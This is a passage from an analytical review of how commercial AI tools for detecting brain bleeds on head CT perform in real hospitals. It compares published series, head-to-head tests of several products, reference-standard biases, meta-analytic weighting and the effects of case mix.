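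Low prevalence explains only part of the poor PPV. Of every 1,000 scans at the service, 27 show a bleed. With the accuracy stated on its label, CINA would flag 25 of these and raise 24 false flags, so about half its flags would be right. In practice it flagged 20 of the bleeds and raised 77 false flags. Artefacts, old strokes, calcium deposits and the after-effects of surgery accounted for many of the false flags, and others had no apparent cause.

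Del Gaizo and colleagues also measured how long radiologists spent reading each scan. Scans without a bleed took a mean of 9 minutes 40 seconds if the software falsely flagged them and 8 minutes 38 seconds if it did not. Unremarkable scans had taken 8 minutes 25 seconds before the service installed the software. Scans with a bleed that the software missed took 14 minutes 23 seconds, 49 seconds longer than those with a bleed it flagged. The investigators concluded that the longer reading times might outweigh the tool's benefits in a service with many scans and few bleeds.

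The flag may not account for all of the extra minute spent on a falsely flagged scan. Scans with surgical changes or old strokes are more likely to trigger the software and would take longer to read anyway. Even if the flag caused the whole difference, 4,464 false flags at 62 seconds each come to about 77 hours over 14 months, under 1% of the time the radiologists spent reading these scans. A fairer comparison includes all scans without a bleed, flagged or not. Their mean reading time after installation was about 8 minutes 43 seconds, 18 seconds longer than before. Most of that increase comes from unflagged scans, so false flags cannot explain it, but changes in staff or patients between the two periods could.

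Even so, *Trust Calibration, False-Alarm Burden, and Self-Reported Vigilance Behaviors Among Radiologists* (Del Gaizo, 2026), a later survey of a national teleradiology network, found that radiologists using a cleared bleed tool reported a substantial burden of false alarms and trusted the tool only under certain conditions.

### Series published since 2025

In newer studies, sensitivity is still below the figures on the labels. Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested qER, made by India's Qure.ai, on adults with head injuries at the University Hospital of Poitiers in France. The FDA cleared qER in 2020, according to Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. In Poitiers the software also outlined the suspected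 bleed, which triage software in the US is not allowed to do.

The series included 682 scans from August 2023 to January 2024, of which 98 (14.4%) showed a bleed. Two radiologists, one of them an expert neuroradiologist, reviewed every scan without seeing qER's results. The software flagged 87 of the bleeds (88.8%) and wrongly flagged 46 other scans, for a specificity of 92.1% and a PPV of 65.4%. Sensitivity was 85.5% after minor injuries and 93% after major ones. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon reviewed the 11 missed bleeds and placed ten in the mildest category of a severity scale. The eleventh was a small bleed in the ventricles of an 83-year-old who had fallen and who went home without surgery after four days of observation.

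At night, residents in Poitiers wrote their preliminary reports without access to qER, which allowed a direct comparison on 164 scans, 21 of them with a bleed. The residents found 18 of the bleeds and qER flagged 19, including two of the three that the residents had missed. Mabit and colleagues calculate that residents and software together would have reached a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 99.3%. This calculation assumes that residents would accept every correct flag and dismiss almost every false one, which nobody tested. qER raised six false flags on these scans, and a specificity of 99.3% allows only one false alarm among the 143 scans without a bleed.

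Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, compared RapidAI's Rapid ICH with a first-year resident at a Danish hospital who had spent three months in neuroradiology. They took 880 consecutive emergency scans from the summer of 2021 and excluded 36 that were incomplete or badly spoiled by movement or metal. Two senior neuroradiologists read the other 844 without seeing the tool's flags. They disagreed about only two scans when judging whether there was a bleed, and settled on 63 scans with bleeds (7.5%). The resident then read the same images.

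| | Rapid ICH | First-year resident |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, of 63 | 55 | 60 |
| False alarms, among 781 scans without a bleed | 203 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 87.3% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 74.0% | 90.8% |
| PPV | 21.3% | 45.5% |

Rapid ICH's sensitivity was close to the 89.9% stated when the FDA cleared this version, and with 63 bleeds the difference could easily be due to chance. Its specificity was well below the stated 94.3%, and it flagged almost a third of all the scans. Of its 203 false flags, 71 were due to thickened dura and 58 to calcium in the choroid plexus, the tissue in the ventricles that makes cerebrospinal fluid. Such calcium deposits become more common with age, and the patients' median age was 67. The bleeds it missed measured 6 mm at most.

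One resident cannot represent all residents, and this one was reading for a study in normal working hours. The 72 false alarms suggest that the resident called a bleed whenever in doubt, whereas the Poitiers residents, whose reports were used in patient care, raised one false alarm in 143 scans. The resident still outperformed the software on both measures, as did residents in Geneva. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes an Alabama trial in which radiologists alone were more accurate than Aidoc's tool alone.

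The Danish study appeared in 2026 but tested version 1.0 of Rapid ICH, which was current in 2021. Antulov and colleagues cite a test of version 3.0 on scans with a realistic haemorrhage prevalence of 10.7%, in which sensitivity was 96.2% and specificity 99.5%. A hospital that installs Rapid ICH now may therefore see far fewer false flags than the Danish hospital did.

### The series side by side

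The last column of the table shows each PPV recalculated for a prevalence of 10%, so that differences in prevalence do not affect the comparison. The row for the Australian hospital covers only its emergency scans.

| Study | Tool and country | Scans | Prevalence | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | PPV at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and colleagues, 2021 | Aidoc, US | 3,605 | 9.7% | Neuroradiologist's reading | 92.3% | 97.7% | 81.3% | 82% |
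| Seyam and colleagues, 2022 | Aidoc, Switzerland | 3,017 | 14.3% | Final report | 87.2% | 93.9% | 70.5% | 61% |
| *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, 2022 | Aidoc, Australia | 884 | 6.3% | Neuroradiologist's review | 82.1% | 97.0% | 64.8% | 75% |
| Trang and colleagues, 2024 | Aidoc, US | 9,736 | 13.7% | Radiologist's final determination | 85.2% | 94.3% | 70.5% | 62% |
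| Nada and colleagues, 2024 | Unnamed cleared tool, US | 5,600 | 18.2% | Neuroradiologists' readings | 88.9% | 95.7% | 82.3% | 70% |
| Del Gaizo and colleagues, 2024 | CINA, US | 58,321 | 2.7% | Radiologist's report | 75.6% | 92.1% | 21.1% | 52% |
| Mabit and colleagues, 2025 | qER, France | 682 | 14.4% | Two experts, every scan | 88.8% | 92.1% | 65.4% | 56% |
| Antulov and colleagues, 2026 | Rapid ICH 1.0, Denmark | 844 | 7.5% | Two experts, every scan | 87.3% | 74.0% | 21.3% | 27% |
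| Pedrini and colleagues, 2026 | Aidoc, Switzerland | 2,153 | 15.4% | Attending's final report | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% | 63% |

Across the nine studies, the tools flagged about 4,400 of 5,260 bleeds, or 84%. The veterans' service supplied 30% of those bleeds. Without it, the tools flagged 87%, which is also the median of all nine studies. The three most recent results, from 84% to 89%, are within the range of the earlier ones.

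CINA in the veterans' service and Rapid ICH in Denmark had almost the same PPV, about 21%. CINA's was low because few of the veterans' service's patients had bleeds, whereas Rapid ICH flagged ordinary signs of ageing as blood. In a hospital with a prevalence of 10%, CINA's PPV would rise to 52% and Rapid ICH's only to 27%.

Some of these figures are probably somewhat too high because the studies excluded certain scans. Mabit and colleagues dropped 67 scans that had no qER result, Del Gaizo and colleagues dropped the errors, and Antulov and colleagues dropped the worst images.

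### How the reference standard moves the numbers

Several of these series use the radiologist's report as the reference standard, so a bleed that the radiologist missed counts as no bleed. The software's result is then scored as correct if it also missed the bleed, and as a false positive if it flagged it.

Some researchers try to fix this by asking an expert to re-read only the scans on which the software and the report disagree. This takes much less work than re-reading every scan, and it recovers the bleeds that only the software detected. But nobody re-reads the scans that both classified as clear, so the bleeds that both missed remain uncounted.

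Suppose a hospital's scans contain 100 bleeds. The radiologists report 92 and miss 8 small ones. The software flags 82 of the reported bleeds and 3 of the 8 the radiologists missed, so neither the radiologists nor the software find the remaining 5.

| Reference standard | Bleeds counted | Of these, flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 92 | 82 | 89.1% |
| Reports, with discordant scans re-read | 95 | 85 | 89.5% |
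| Experts re-read every scan | 100 | 85 | 85.0% |

Re-reading only the scans on which the radiologist and the software disagreed barely changes the sensitivity here. Sensitivity is still overestimated because radiologists and software tend to miss the same small bleeds. If their misses were unrelated, they would rarely coincide, and this method would work well.

Accuracy studies can leave a large number of scans without a second reading. Aidoc's *Effectiveness of a convolutional neural network artificial intelligence algorithm* summarises a study of 8,468 scans from 29 facilities, in which a language program sorted the radiologists' reports into bleed or no bleed. The software and the reports agreed on 288 bleeds and 7,950 clear scans, and three radiologists re-read only the 132 scans on which they disagreed. If one in 400 of the 7,950 scans contained a bleed, the study missed about 20 bleeds.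 The Berlin study by Kundisch and colleagues used the same method.

Radiologists' reports sometimes miss bleeds, so some flags counted as false may have been correct. Seyam and colleagues cite a study in which 16 of 996 bleeds (1.6%) were found only when researchers ran a tool over scans that radiologists had already read. Aidoc reports that radiologists missed 10 of 199 (5%) at a teleradiology service in Germany and Austria. At the higher rate, about 80 of the veterans' service's 4,464 false flags could have been real bleeds. That would raise CINA's PPV only from 21.1% to 22.5%, so missed bleeds cannot account for its low PPV.

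Another problem arises when radiologists can see the flags while they write their reports. A flag may persuade a doubtful radiologist to report a bleed, and the absence of one may persuade another not to, so the reference standard becomes biased towards the software's answer. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2023) left the Wisconsin series out of its pooled estimate because the software's output had informed the series' reference standard. The software disagreed with the neuroradiologist on 3.1% of scans in that series, or about 112, but the published accuracy figures imply only 101 errors, so the final verdict apparently matched the software's answer in about 11 of the disagreements.

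In the Poitiers study, qER's results may have indirectly influenced even the blinded expert reviewers. The two reviewers did not see those results, but they did see the existing reports, and radiologists had access to qER's results when they wrote the daytime ones. The reviewers corrected the reported finding in only three of 682 cases, where the reports had missed one bleed and recorded two that were not there. qER had been right in all three.

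Researchers also differ on what counts as a bleed. Antulov and colleagues counted only bright blood, above 60 HU. Seyam and colleagues counted blood of any age, including 27 chronic subdural haematomas, which are old collections that have usually darkened on CT. Aidoc's tool flagged 9 of these. Excluding all 27 would have raised its sensitivity from 87% to about 91%, a bigger difference than the gap between most of the series in the table.

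### Why pooled estimates come out higher

Reviews that pool many studies report more favourable results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent large review, pools 51 studies and reports a sensitivity of 94.5% (95% confidence interval 92.4–96.0%) and a specificity of 95.3% (93.1–96.9%). The review concludes that the algorithms are as accurate as experienced clinicians. None of the nine series above reached that sensitivity.

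Hospitals cannot buy most of the pooled algorithms. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a sensitivity of 90.7% (87.1–93.4%) for the FDA-cleared tools and 95.5% (93.4–96.9%) for the rest, with nearly the same specificity. They describe the two groups as comparable, but the cleared tools missed bleeds about twice as often (9.3% against 4.5%). This gap doesn't show that cleared software is worse, because researchers tested all the cleared tools on hospitals' own scans but tested many of the others on public datasets. Of the 39 studies that used public data, 36 used the same dataset, from a Radiological Society of North America competition.

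The choice of scans raises the estimate further. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded studies of postoperative, chronic and follow-up scans, which every emergency department receives and which are among the hardest for the software. Many studies also test an algorithm on a roughly even mix of bleeds and clear scans, and researchers who assemble such a mix tend to pick obvious bleeds and healthy brains. For example, Antulov and colleagues report that the specificity of Rapid ICH 1.0 was 95.3% in a test where 52% of scans showed a bleed, 84.4% in consecutive patients with suspected stroke, and 74% in their own series.

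Large series also count for less in a pooled estimate than their size suggests. A random-effects model, the usual method, assumes that the true accuracy differs from study to study, and it gives study $i$ a weight of roughly

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $s_i^2$ is the study's own sampling error and $\tau^2$ is the variance between studies. Meta-analysts do this calculation on the log-odds of sensitivity. The veterans' series, with 1,576 bleeds, has an $s_i^2$ of about 0.003. A study that caught 95 of 100 bleeds has one of about 0.21. If $\tau^2$ is 0.8, which would put two-thirds of studies between about 87% and 98% around the pooled figure, the weights are 1.25 and 0.99. The veterans' series has almost 16 times as many bleeds and gets a quarter more weight. This is reasonable if the question is how the average study turned out. A patient is more likely to meet the software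 in a large service than in a test set of 40 people, and some of the studies in the review are that small.

Selective reporting probably adds to the effect. Karamian and Seifi (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Deep Learning for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled 58 studies and found a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 94%, but they used only the best model from each study that compared several. The smaller studies' sensitivities were also spread unevenly around the average, which suggests that poor results were less likely to be published. The 11 prospective studies, which analysed scans as they came in, had a pooled sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 79%, compared with 93% and 85% for the retrospective studies.

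An earlier review, published in 2023, had stricter entry rules and lower estimates. Agarwal and colleagues screened 42,870 records up to September 2021 and included only 16 studies. The test scans had to include other abnormalities as well as bleeds and normal brains, and had to come from a different time or place than the training scans. The first requirement alone excluded 1,239 studies. Ten of the 16 studies were pooled for bleeds, giving a sensitivity of 90% (85–94%) and a specificity of 90% (83–95%). The higher estimates in later reviews may partly reflect better software, but those reviews also included many more kinds of test.

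Sachithananthan, Chitravanshi and colleagues (June 2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, included eight studies but did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in design and reference standard. Sensitivity ranged from 73% to 95%, and they judged the evidence to be of low quality, mostly because of how researchers had selected the patients. Two of the eight studies, the Wisconsin series and a Belgian study of 500 scans, tested Aidoc's tool. In the Belgian study, which used three neuroradiologists as the reference standard, sensitivity was 84% and PPV was 61%, both well below the Wisconsin figures. The hospitals differed in their patients and reference standards, and neither study can show how much of the gap is due to those differences rather than the software.

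## Different tools tested on the same scans

Studies that test two tools on different scans cannot show which tool is better, because the scans differ as well as the software. Running both tools on the same scans keeps the patients, scanners and reference standard the same, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the products or from how they were installed.

Even within a single study, differences in accuracy can come from the scans as well as the tools. Khoruzhaya and colleagues evaluated three AI services in Moscow, each on its own set of 1,071 to 1,200 scans. Bleeds were present in 48% of scans in one set, 21% in another and 26% in the third. Specificity was 75% for the service tested on the first set and 91% and 92% for the others. That service may be more prone to false alarms, or its scans may have contained more old strokes and surgical changes.

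A shared set also makes the statistics simpler. Bleeds that both tools find, or both miss, reveal no difference between them, so the comparison depends on the bleeds that only one tool finds. If the tools are equally sensitive, each of those is like a coin toss. When one tool finds $n$ bleeds that the other misses, and the other finds none in return, the probability of so one-sided a result in either direction is

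$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For four bleeds this is 12.5%, so the result could easily be chance. For six it is about 3%, below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The resulting ranking applies to only one hospital, because a tool trained on data from similar scanners and patients may do better there than elsewhere.

### Three tools in Stockholm

Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three FDA-cleared tools on scans from Södersjukhuset, a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. They started with 4,027 consecutive head CTs from August to December 2022 and analysed 3,902, keeping only each patient's first scan and excluding anyone who had had a head CT in the previous two months. Each tool ran at its vendor's default threshold. One tool was Aidoc's, and the other two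 vendors asked for anonymity, so their products are called tool A and tool B below.

The human readings used for comparison came from the hospital's routine work. An on-call radiologist, usually a resident, reported each scan, and a board-certified radiologist read it again within a few days. There were 49 first readers and 30 second readers.

Both readers and all three tools found no bleed on 3,517 scans, and nobody examined those again. A general radiologist reviewed the other 385, a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful cases, and they confirmed 176 bleeds (4.5% of all scans).

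| | Bleeds found, of 176 | False alarms, among 3,726 scans without a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 108 | 105 | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Tool B | 112 | 94 | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 39 | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| First reader | 152 | 21 | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Second reader | 168 | 17 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 90.8% |

Aidoc's tool found 47 more bleeds than tool B and 51 more than tool A. It also found seven more than the first readers, but that difference could be due to chance. The second readers missed eight bleeds, all of which the first readers had also missed, so the 95.5% sensitivity is the result of double reading. All five sensitivities are probably a little high because they leave out any bleed that both readers and all three tools missed, though this should not change the ranking much.

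Tools A and B found far fewer bleeds than Aidoc's tool and raised more than twice as many false flags, so the default thresholds cannot explain the gap. Lowering their thresholds would have caused more false flags, and raising them would have missed more bleeds, so neither tool could have matched Aidoc's on these scans at any setting.

The way the tools were installed may have affected the results. Aidoc, which publicised the results before the paper appeared, states that its tool ran on the company's own platform and the other two ran through an archive supplier's marketplace for AI software. The hospital reconstructs each head CT as several series, with slices from 0.75 to 5 mm thick, and Järlevi and colleagues do not report which series each tool analysed. If tools A and B received an unsuitable series, their results reflect the set-up as well as the software. A hospital that bought them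 through the same marketplace could have the same problem.

### What set off the false alarms

Järlevi and colleagues also looked for the cause of each false alarm. For tools A and B, the totals are slightly higher than the number of falsely flagged scans because one scan can contain several false findings.

| Cause | Tool A | Tool B | Aidoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falx or venous sinuses (large veins within the dura) | 85 | 7 | 7 |
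| Meningioma, a tumour of the brain's coverings | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Brain tissue | 4 | 23 | 2 |
| Surgical material or thickened dura | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Image artefact | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Calcium deposit | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Blood vessel | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No visible cause | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 110 | 98 | 39 |

The falx and the venous sinuses account for 77% of tool A's false positives. A developer might correct such a consistent error, but the tool would still miss 68 bleeds. Tool B's errors were more varied, and reviewers found nothing in the image to explain 17 of them.

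According to Järlevi and colleagues, a radiologist would easily dismiss many of Aidoc's false alarms as artefacts or normal anatomy. The researchers could see what had triggered each alarm because the vendors supplied images with the suspected bleed outlined or coloured. A radiologist in the United States would not get these images from triage software.

According to a footnote, the final group of scans included no meningiomas, but Aidoc's tool falsely flagged 39 scans, and only 25 false findings remain without its 14 meningiomas. The specificities therefore seem to include the meningiomas. Excluding them would raise Aidoc's specificity from 99.0% to about 99.3%.

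### A simulated pairing of reader and tool

Järlevi and colleagues then calculated how many bleeds a radiologist and a tool might find together, although no radiologist read scans with the software. They counted a bleed as found if either had found it, and they ignored the tool's false flags on the assumption that the radiologist would dismiss every one.

| | First reader alone | With tool A | With tool B | With Aidoc |
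|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, of 176 | 152 | 158 | 155 | 169 |
| Sensitivity | 86.4% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 96.0% |

With Aidoc's tool, the first readers would have found one more bleed than the second readers did, without waiting days for a second reading. The second readers' sensitivity would have risen to 98.9% with the tool. Specificity stays at 99.4% for the first readers and 99.5% for the second because the calculation cannot change it.

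Under the same rule, a tool can never make a radiologist worse. With the one-sided test that Järlevi and colleagues used, five extra bleeds are enough for a statistically significant improvement, and tool A found six. (One table in the paper gives three, but the published p-value of 0.016 fits six, since (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.016.) A significant result is therefore weak evidence that a tool is worth having.

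The number of false flags per extra bleed found is more informative. To find 17 more bleeds with Aidoc's tool, the first readers would have had to dismiss between 18 and 39 false flags, or one or two per extra bleed. The range depends on how many of those flags fell on scans where the readers had already raised a false alarm. Tool A would have produced 14 to 18 false flags per extra bleed, and tool B 24 to 31. A radiologist who has dismissed two dozen false flags in a row may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is correct.

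If the first readers had instead accepted every flag from Aidoc's tool, specificity would have fallen to 98.4% at worst, and PPV to 74%. The assumption that they would accept every correct flag has a larger effect on the results. The bleeds they missed were mainly very small, shallow subdurals over the convexity, and some radiologists would still see nothing on a second look. If the readers had accepted only 9 of the 17 correct flags on these missed bleeds, sensitivity would have been 91.5%.

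Järlevi and colleagues attribute the gain to software and radiologists making different mistakes, but their counts only partly support this. Aidoc's tool missed 7% of the bleeds the first readers found and 29% of those they missed. For tool B, the figures were 28% and 88%. The true overlap in mistakes is probably greater, because the researchers could count a bleed that both readers missed only if a tool flagged it. The hospital plans to install Aidoc's tool and test it in daily use, where Järlevi and colleagues expect it to do somewhat worse.

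### Four tools in Seoul

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions for intracranial hemorrhage*, found much smaller differences in sensitivity. They tested four Korean products on 436 emergency scans taken at Eunpyeong St. Mary's Hospital in February and March 2024. The FDA has cleared JLK-ICH, HyperInsight-ICH and Heuron-ICH, but not AVIEW NeuroCAD, which has Korean approval. Three neuroradiologists read every scan without seeing the software's results and found bleeds in 52 (12%). This was a stronger reference standard than the Stockholm study's.

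The tools found between 44 and 48 of the 52 bleeds, a sensitivity of 85% to 92%, and Heuron-ICH had the highest. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap, four bleeds, was too small to be significant by the coin-toss calculation, even if the best tool had found every bleed that the worst one found.

The tools differed more in how many false flags they raised. HyperInsight-ICH had a specificity that rounds to 100% and a PPV of 98%, or about one false flag among 384 scans without a bleed. AVIEW NeuroCAD had a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 90%, or about five false flags among the same scans. Both tools were significantly better on these measures than JLK-ICH and Heuron-ICH.

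Default thresholds may account for some of the difference between the tools. The three cleared tools also report a score for each scan, and their AUCs were all between 0.96 and 0.99, with no significant differences. But HyperInsight-ICH did significantly better on a curve of PPV against sensitivity, which reflects false flags more than AUC does when bleeds are uncommon, so adjusting the thresholds would probably not make the tools equal.

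Every bleed that any of the tools missed was small, and most were subarachnoid. The median volume of the missed bleeds appears to have been 0.30 to 0.73 ml, depending on the tool (equivalent to a cube 7 to 9 mm wide), compared with about 16 ml for those found. Kim and colleagues give these volumes in cubic millimetres but seem to mean millilitres. A bleed of 0.3 cubic millimetres would be smaller than one voxel on slices 4 mm thick, and too small to outline by hand.

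The cutoff between small and large bleeds, printed as 10 mm³, would then be 10 ml. All four tools found every bleed above this size, but missed between 17% and 35% of the smaller ones. Those percentages are consistent with about 23 small bleeds. The tools therefore did not differ on the large bleeds, which made up more than half of the 52.

Kim and colleagues conclude that no tool is best for every purpose, partly because AVIEW NeuroCAD measured the volume of blood most accurately. Volume can help doctors plan treatment and follow a bleed over time, but moving a scan to the front of the queue does not require measuring it.

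### Why Stockholm and Seoul disagree

Aidoc found 90% of bleeds in Stockholm, which is within the range for the tools tested in Seoul. Tools A and B found little more than 60%, while every tool in Seoul found at least 85%.

The small number of bleeds in Seoul, 52, cannot explain this. A tool that finds 62% of bleeds would find about 32 of them on average, and would very rarely find 44 by chance. With so few bleeds, a difference of ten percentage points between two tools could go undetected, but a difference of 27 points would be very unlikely to.

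Exclusions made the Seoul scans easier. Kim and colleagues started with 615 scans and removed 179 (29%): 63 follow-up scans, 71 with metal artefacts, 21 with motion artefacts, 15 from patients who had had part of the skull removed, 7 with bleeding of mixed ages and 2 with bleeding from a tumour. Järlevi and colleagues excluded only 3% of their initial scans. But the Stockholm hospital has no neurosurgical department, so it probably sees few patients who have just had brain surgery.

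The exclusions in Seoul probably raised the tools' sensitivities there, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Nine of the excluded scans certainly showed a bleed. If bleeds were as common in the other excluded first scans as in those that remained, there were about 13 more. At worst, the tools would have missed all 22 or so, and their sensitivities would have fallen to between 59% and 65%. Exclusions explain even less of the false flags in Stockholm. Without the meningiomas, surgical changes and artefacts, tool A would still have 95 of its 110 false findings and tool B 71 of its 98.

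At Seoul's prevalence of 12%, the sensitivity and specificity measured in Stockholm would give a PPV of 92% for Aidoc's tool, 77% for tool B and 75% for tool A. Much of the Seoul tools' apparent PPV advantage over Aidoc's therefore comes from the higher prevalence of haemorrhage in Seoul.

The remaining possible explanations are the products and the mix of bleeds. The two studies may have had no product in common. The FDA cleared the three Seoul tools in 2024 and 2025, according to Weissflog and colleagues. Stockholm may also have had more small bleeds, since its first readers missed 14% of them, but Aidoc's tool found 90% of those same bleeds. The main cause of the low figures for tools A and B is probably weak or poorly installed products. Running the Seoul tools on the Stockholm scans would show how much the mix of bleeds contributed.

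### Other comparisons on shared scans

Two American comparisons also found a wide gap between tools, but both accounts come from the company whose tool did better. Aidoc's *How High-Performance Clinical AI Helps Institutions Meet AHA/ASA Guidelines for Intracerebral Hemorrhage* summarises a study in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* of more than 4,000 scans from one academic institution. Aidoc's tool had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 97.4%, compared with 59.5% and 99.0% for an unnamed competitor. Aidoc's tool missed 20 bleeds and the competitor's missed 145, mostly subdural and subarachnoid.

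Aidoc names Viz.ai as the competitor in the other comparison, which covers 1,192 scans taken at an academic centre over six weeks in 2023. Aidoc's tool had a sensitivity of 99.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 68.7% and 99.6% for Viz.ai's. The summary lists 147 bleeds, but the sensitivity figures fit a total of about 130. Aidoc's tool failed to process 10 scans that Viz.ai's analysed. Neither summary identifies the hospital, so the two studies may overlap.

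The 99.2% sensitivity of Aidoc's tool is high largely because radiologists reviewed only the scans on which the two tools disagreed. Aidoc's tool could therefore be marked as missing a bleed only if Viz.ai's had found it, and there were very few such cases. The difference between the tools is more reliable than either sensitivity. In a series of 4,203 scans that tested only Viz ICH, its sensitivity was 85.3%, which shows how much the hospital and the reference standard can affect the result for one product.

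Different thresholds could explain part of the gap in both American studies. Unlike tools A and B in Stockholm, the competitors raised fewer false flags than Aidoc's tool, as one would expect if their makers had chosen higher thresholds. A hospital that could not change the threshold would still get the lower sensitivity.

An Australian comparison, *A battle of the brains* (Tang, 2023), found closer results. It tested Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise and another commercial tool on 1,241 scans that two radiologists had read independently. Sensitivities were 84.9% and 88.1%, and specificities were 91.1% and 96.9%. Tang reports no significant differences. That is believable for sensitivity, but a specificity gap of almost six points is too large to be chance unless very few of the scans were free of bleeding.

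Two versions of one product can differ in accuracy as much as two separate products. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* compares an early and a later prototype on 996 scans with 103 bleeds. Sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 88.3% with the later version, while specificity fell from 97.5% to 95.1%. The later version found 11 more bleeds but raised 44 false alarms instead of 22. The Stockholm scans date from 2022, and the companies may have changed all three tools since the test.

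### What anonymity hides from buyers

The two companies in Stockholm stayed anonymous, citing commercial confidentiality. Hospitals can therefore learn that two FDA-cleared tools missed more than a third of bleeds, but not which two. A hospital that already uses one of them has no reason to suspect its own software more than any other, and it cannot ask the vendor whether a later version still mistakes the falx for blood.

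Aidoc agreed to be named, came first, and promoted the results on a page titled *Not All AI Is Equal*. The other companies were anonymous, and Järlevi and colleagues do not state whether those companies asked for anonymity before or after seeing their results. If companies tend to agree to be named only when their results are good, published results for named tools will overstate how well the tools on sale perform overall.

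Companies have avoided open comparison in other ways. *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Jiang, Ozkara and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that the American Society of Functional Neuroradiology ran on 1,201 head CTs from five institutions. The organisers invited companies and universities, but no company took part. The four academic teams that finished did little better than chance at detecting bleeds and other abnormalities, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.59.

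When Weissflog and colleagues asked the makers of 19 commercial tools about internal validation studies, none disclosed any. Of the 32 published studies they found, 12 concerned Aidoc's tool. Among tools approved for sale in Europe, 11 of 19 publications were about a single product and two products had none, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Momentum builds for AI use in intracranial hemorrhage cases*.

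The Seoul study named all four tools, so buyers can see that JLK-ICH and Heuron-ICH raised more false alarms than the other two. The makers lent the hospital demonstration versions but had no say in the study's design or the decision to publish.

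## Why accuracy changes with the bleed, the patient, the scanner and the hospital

The same product can find very different shares of bleeds in different hospitals. Aidoc's tool found 90% in Stockholm but only 68.2% in a study of 2,188 scans from a single hospital, which Weissflog and colleagues included in their review. Differences in reference standards, exclusions and software versions account for some of this variation. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the bleeds, the patients' other conditions and the way each hospital makes its images.

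### The Emory series

The most detailed evidence comes from Emory University, where Chavoshi and colleagues studied 52,719 head CTs that a commercial bleed tool had processed over one year. Their conference abstract does not name the tool. To compare accuracy between kinds of bleed, they used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract each bleed's type, location, age and size from radiologists' free-text reports.

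Three residents labelled 500 scans by hand, recording whether there was a bleed and up to 36 further details, and board-certified radiologists decided the final labels for 100 of them. The researchers then wrote a prompt instructing GPT-4o to produce the same labels from report text. They refined the prompt on 400 reports and tested it on the 100 that the board-certified radiologists had labelled. GPT-4o's labels had a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 97% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining reports, and the researchers compared those labels with the tool's flags.

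Excluding postoperative bleeds and cases in which the radiologist was uncertain left 48,208 scans, of which 3,136 (6.5%) showed a bleed. The tool's sensitivity was 81.5% and its specificity 97.4%, compared with 93.6% and 92.3% in the FDA clearance test. It therefore missed almost three times as many bleeds as the clearance test suggested, but raised only a third as many false alarms. A higher operating threshold would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so differences between patients may not explain the whole gap.

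Labelling errors could also have lowered the measured sensitivity, because clear scans outnumbered bleeds by 14 to one. If GPT-4o wrongly recorded a bleed in just 0.5% of the clear scans, about 225 of the 3,136 recorded bleeds were false. The tool would rightly have left nearly all of those scans unflagged, but each unflagged scan would have counted as a miss, and the tool's sensitivity for real bleeds would have been about 88%. GPT-4o's error rate on whether a scan showed a bleed must have been well below the 3% found across all the labels. At 3%, more than two-fifths of the recorded bleeds would have been false, and the measured sensitivity could not have reached 60%. But a test on 100 reports is too small to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. The differences between groups of bleeds are probably more reliable than the overall sensitivity, unless the errors were concentrated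 in one group.

### Size and case mix

At Emory, the tool flagged 95.9% of bleeds larger than 10 mm and 75.2% of small ones. A hospital's overall sensitivity therefore depends on its case mix. If $p$ is the share of its bleeds that are small,

$$\text{Se} = p \times 75.2\% + (1 - p) \times 95.9\%$$

Suppose two hospitals use the same tool and each see 100 bleeds. The first scans many older people after minor falls, and 80 of its bleeds are small. The tool flags about 60 of those and 19 of the 20 large ones, for a sensitivity of 79%. The second takes patients referred by other hospitals for brain surgery, and only 30 of its bleeds are small. The tool flags about 23 of those and 67 of the 70 large ones, for a sensitivity of 90%.

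| Share of bleeds that are small | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 11% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 89.7% |
| 70% | 81.4% |
| 80% | 79.3% |

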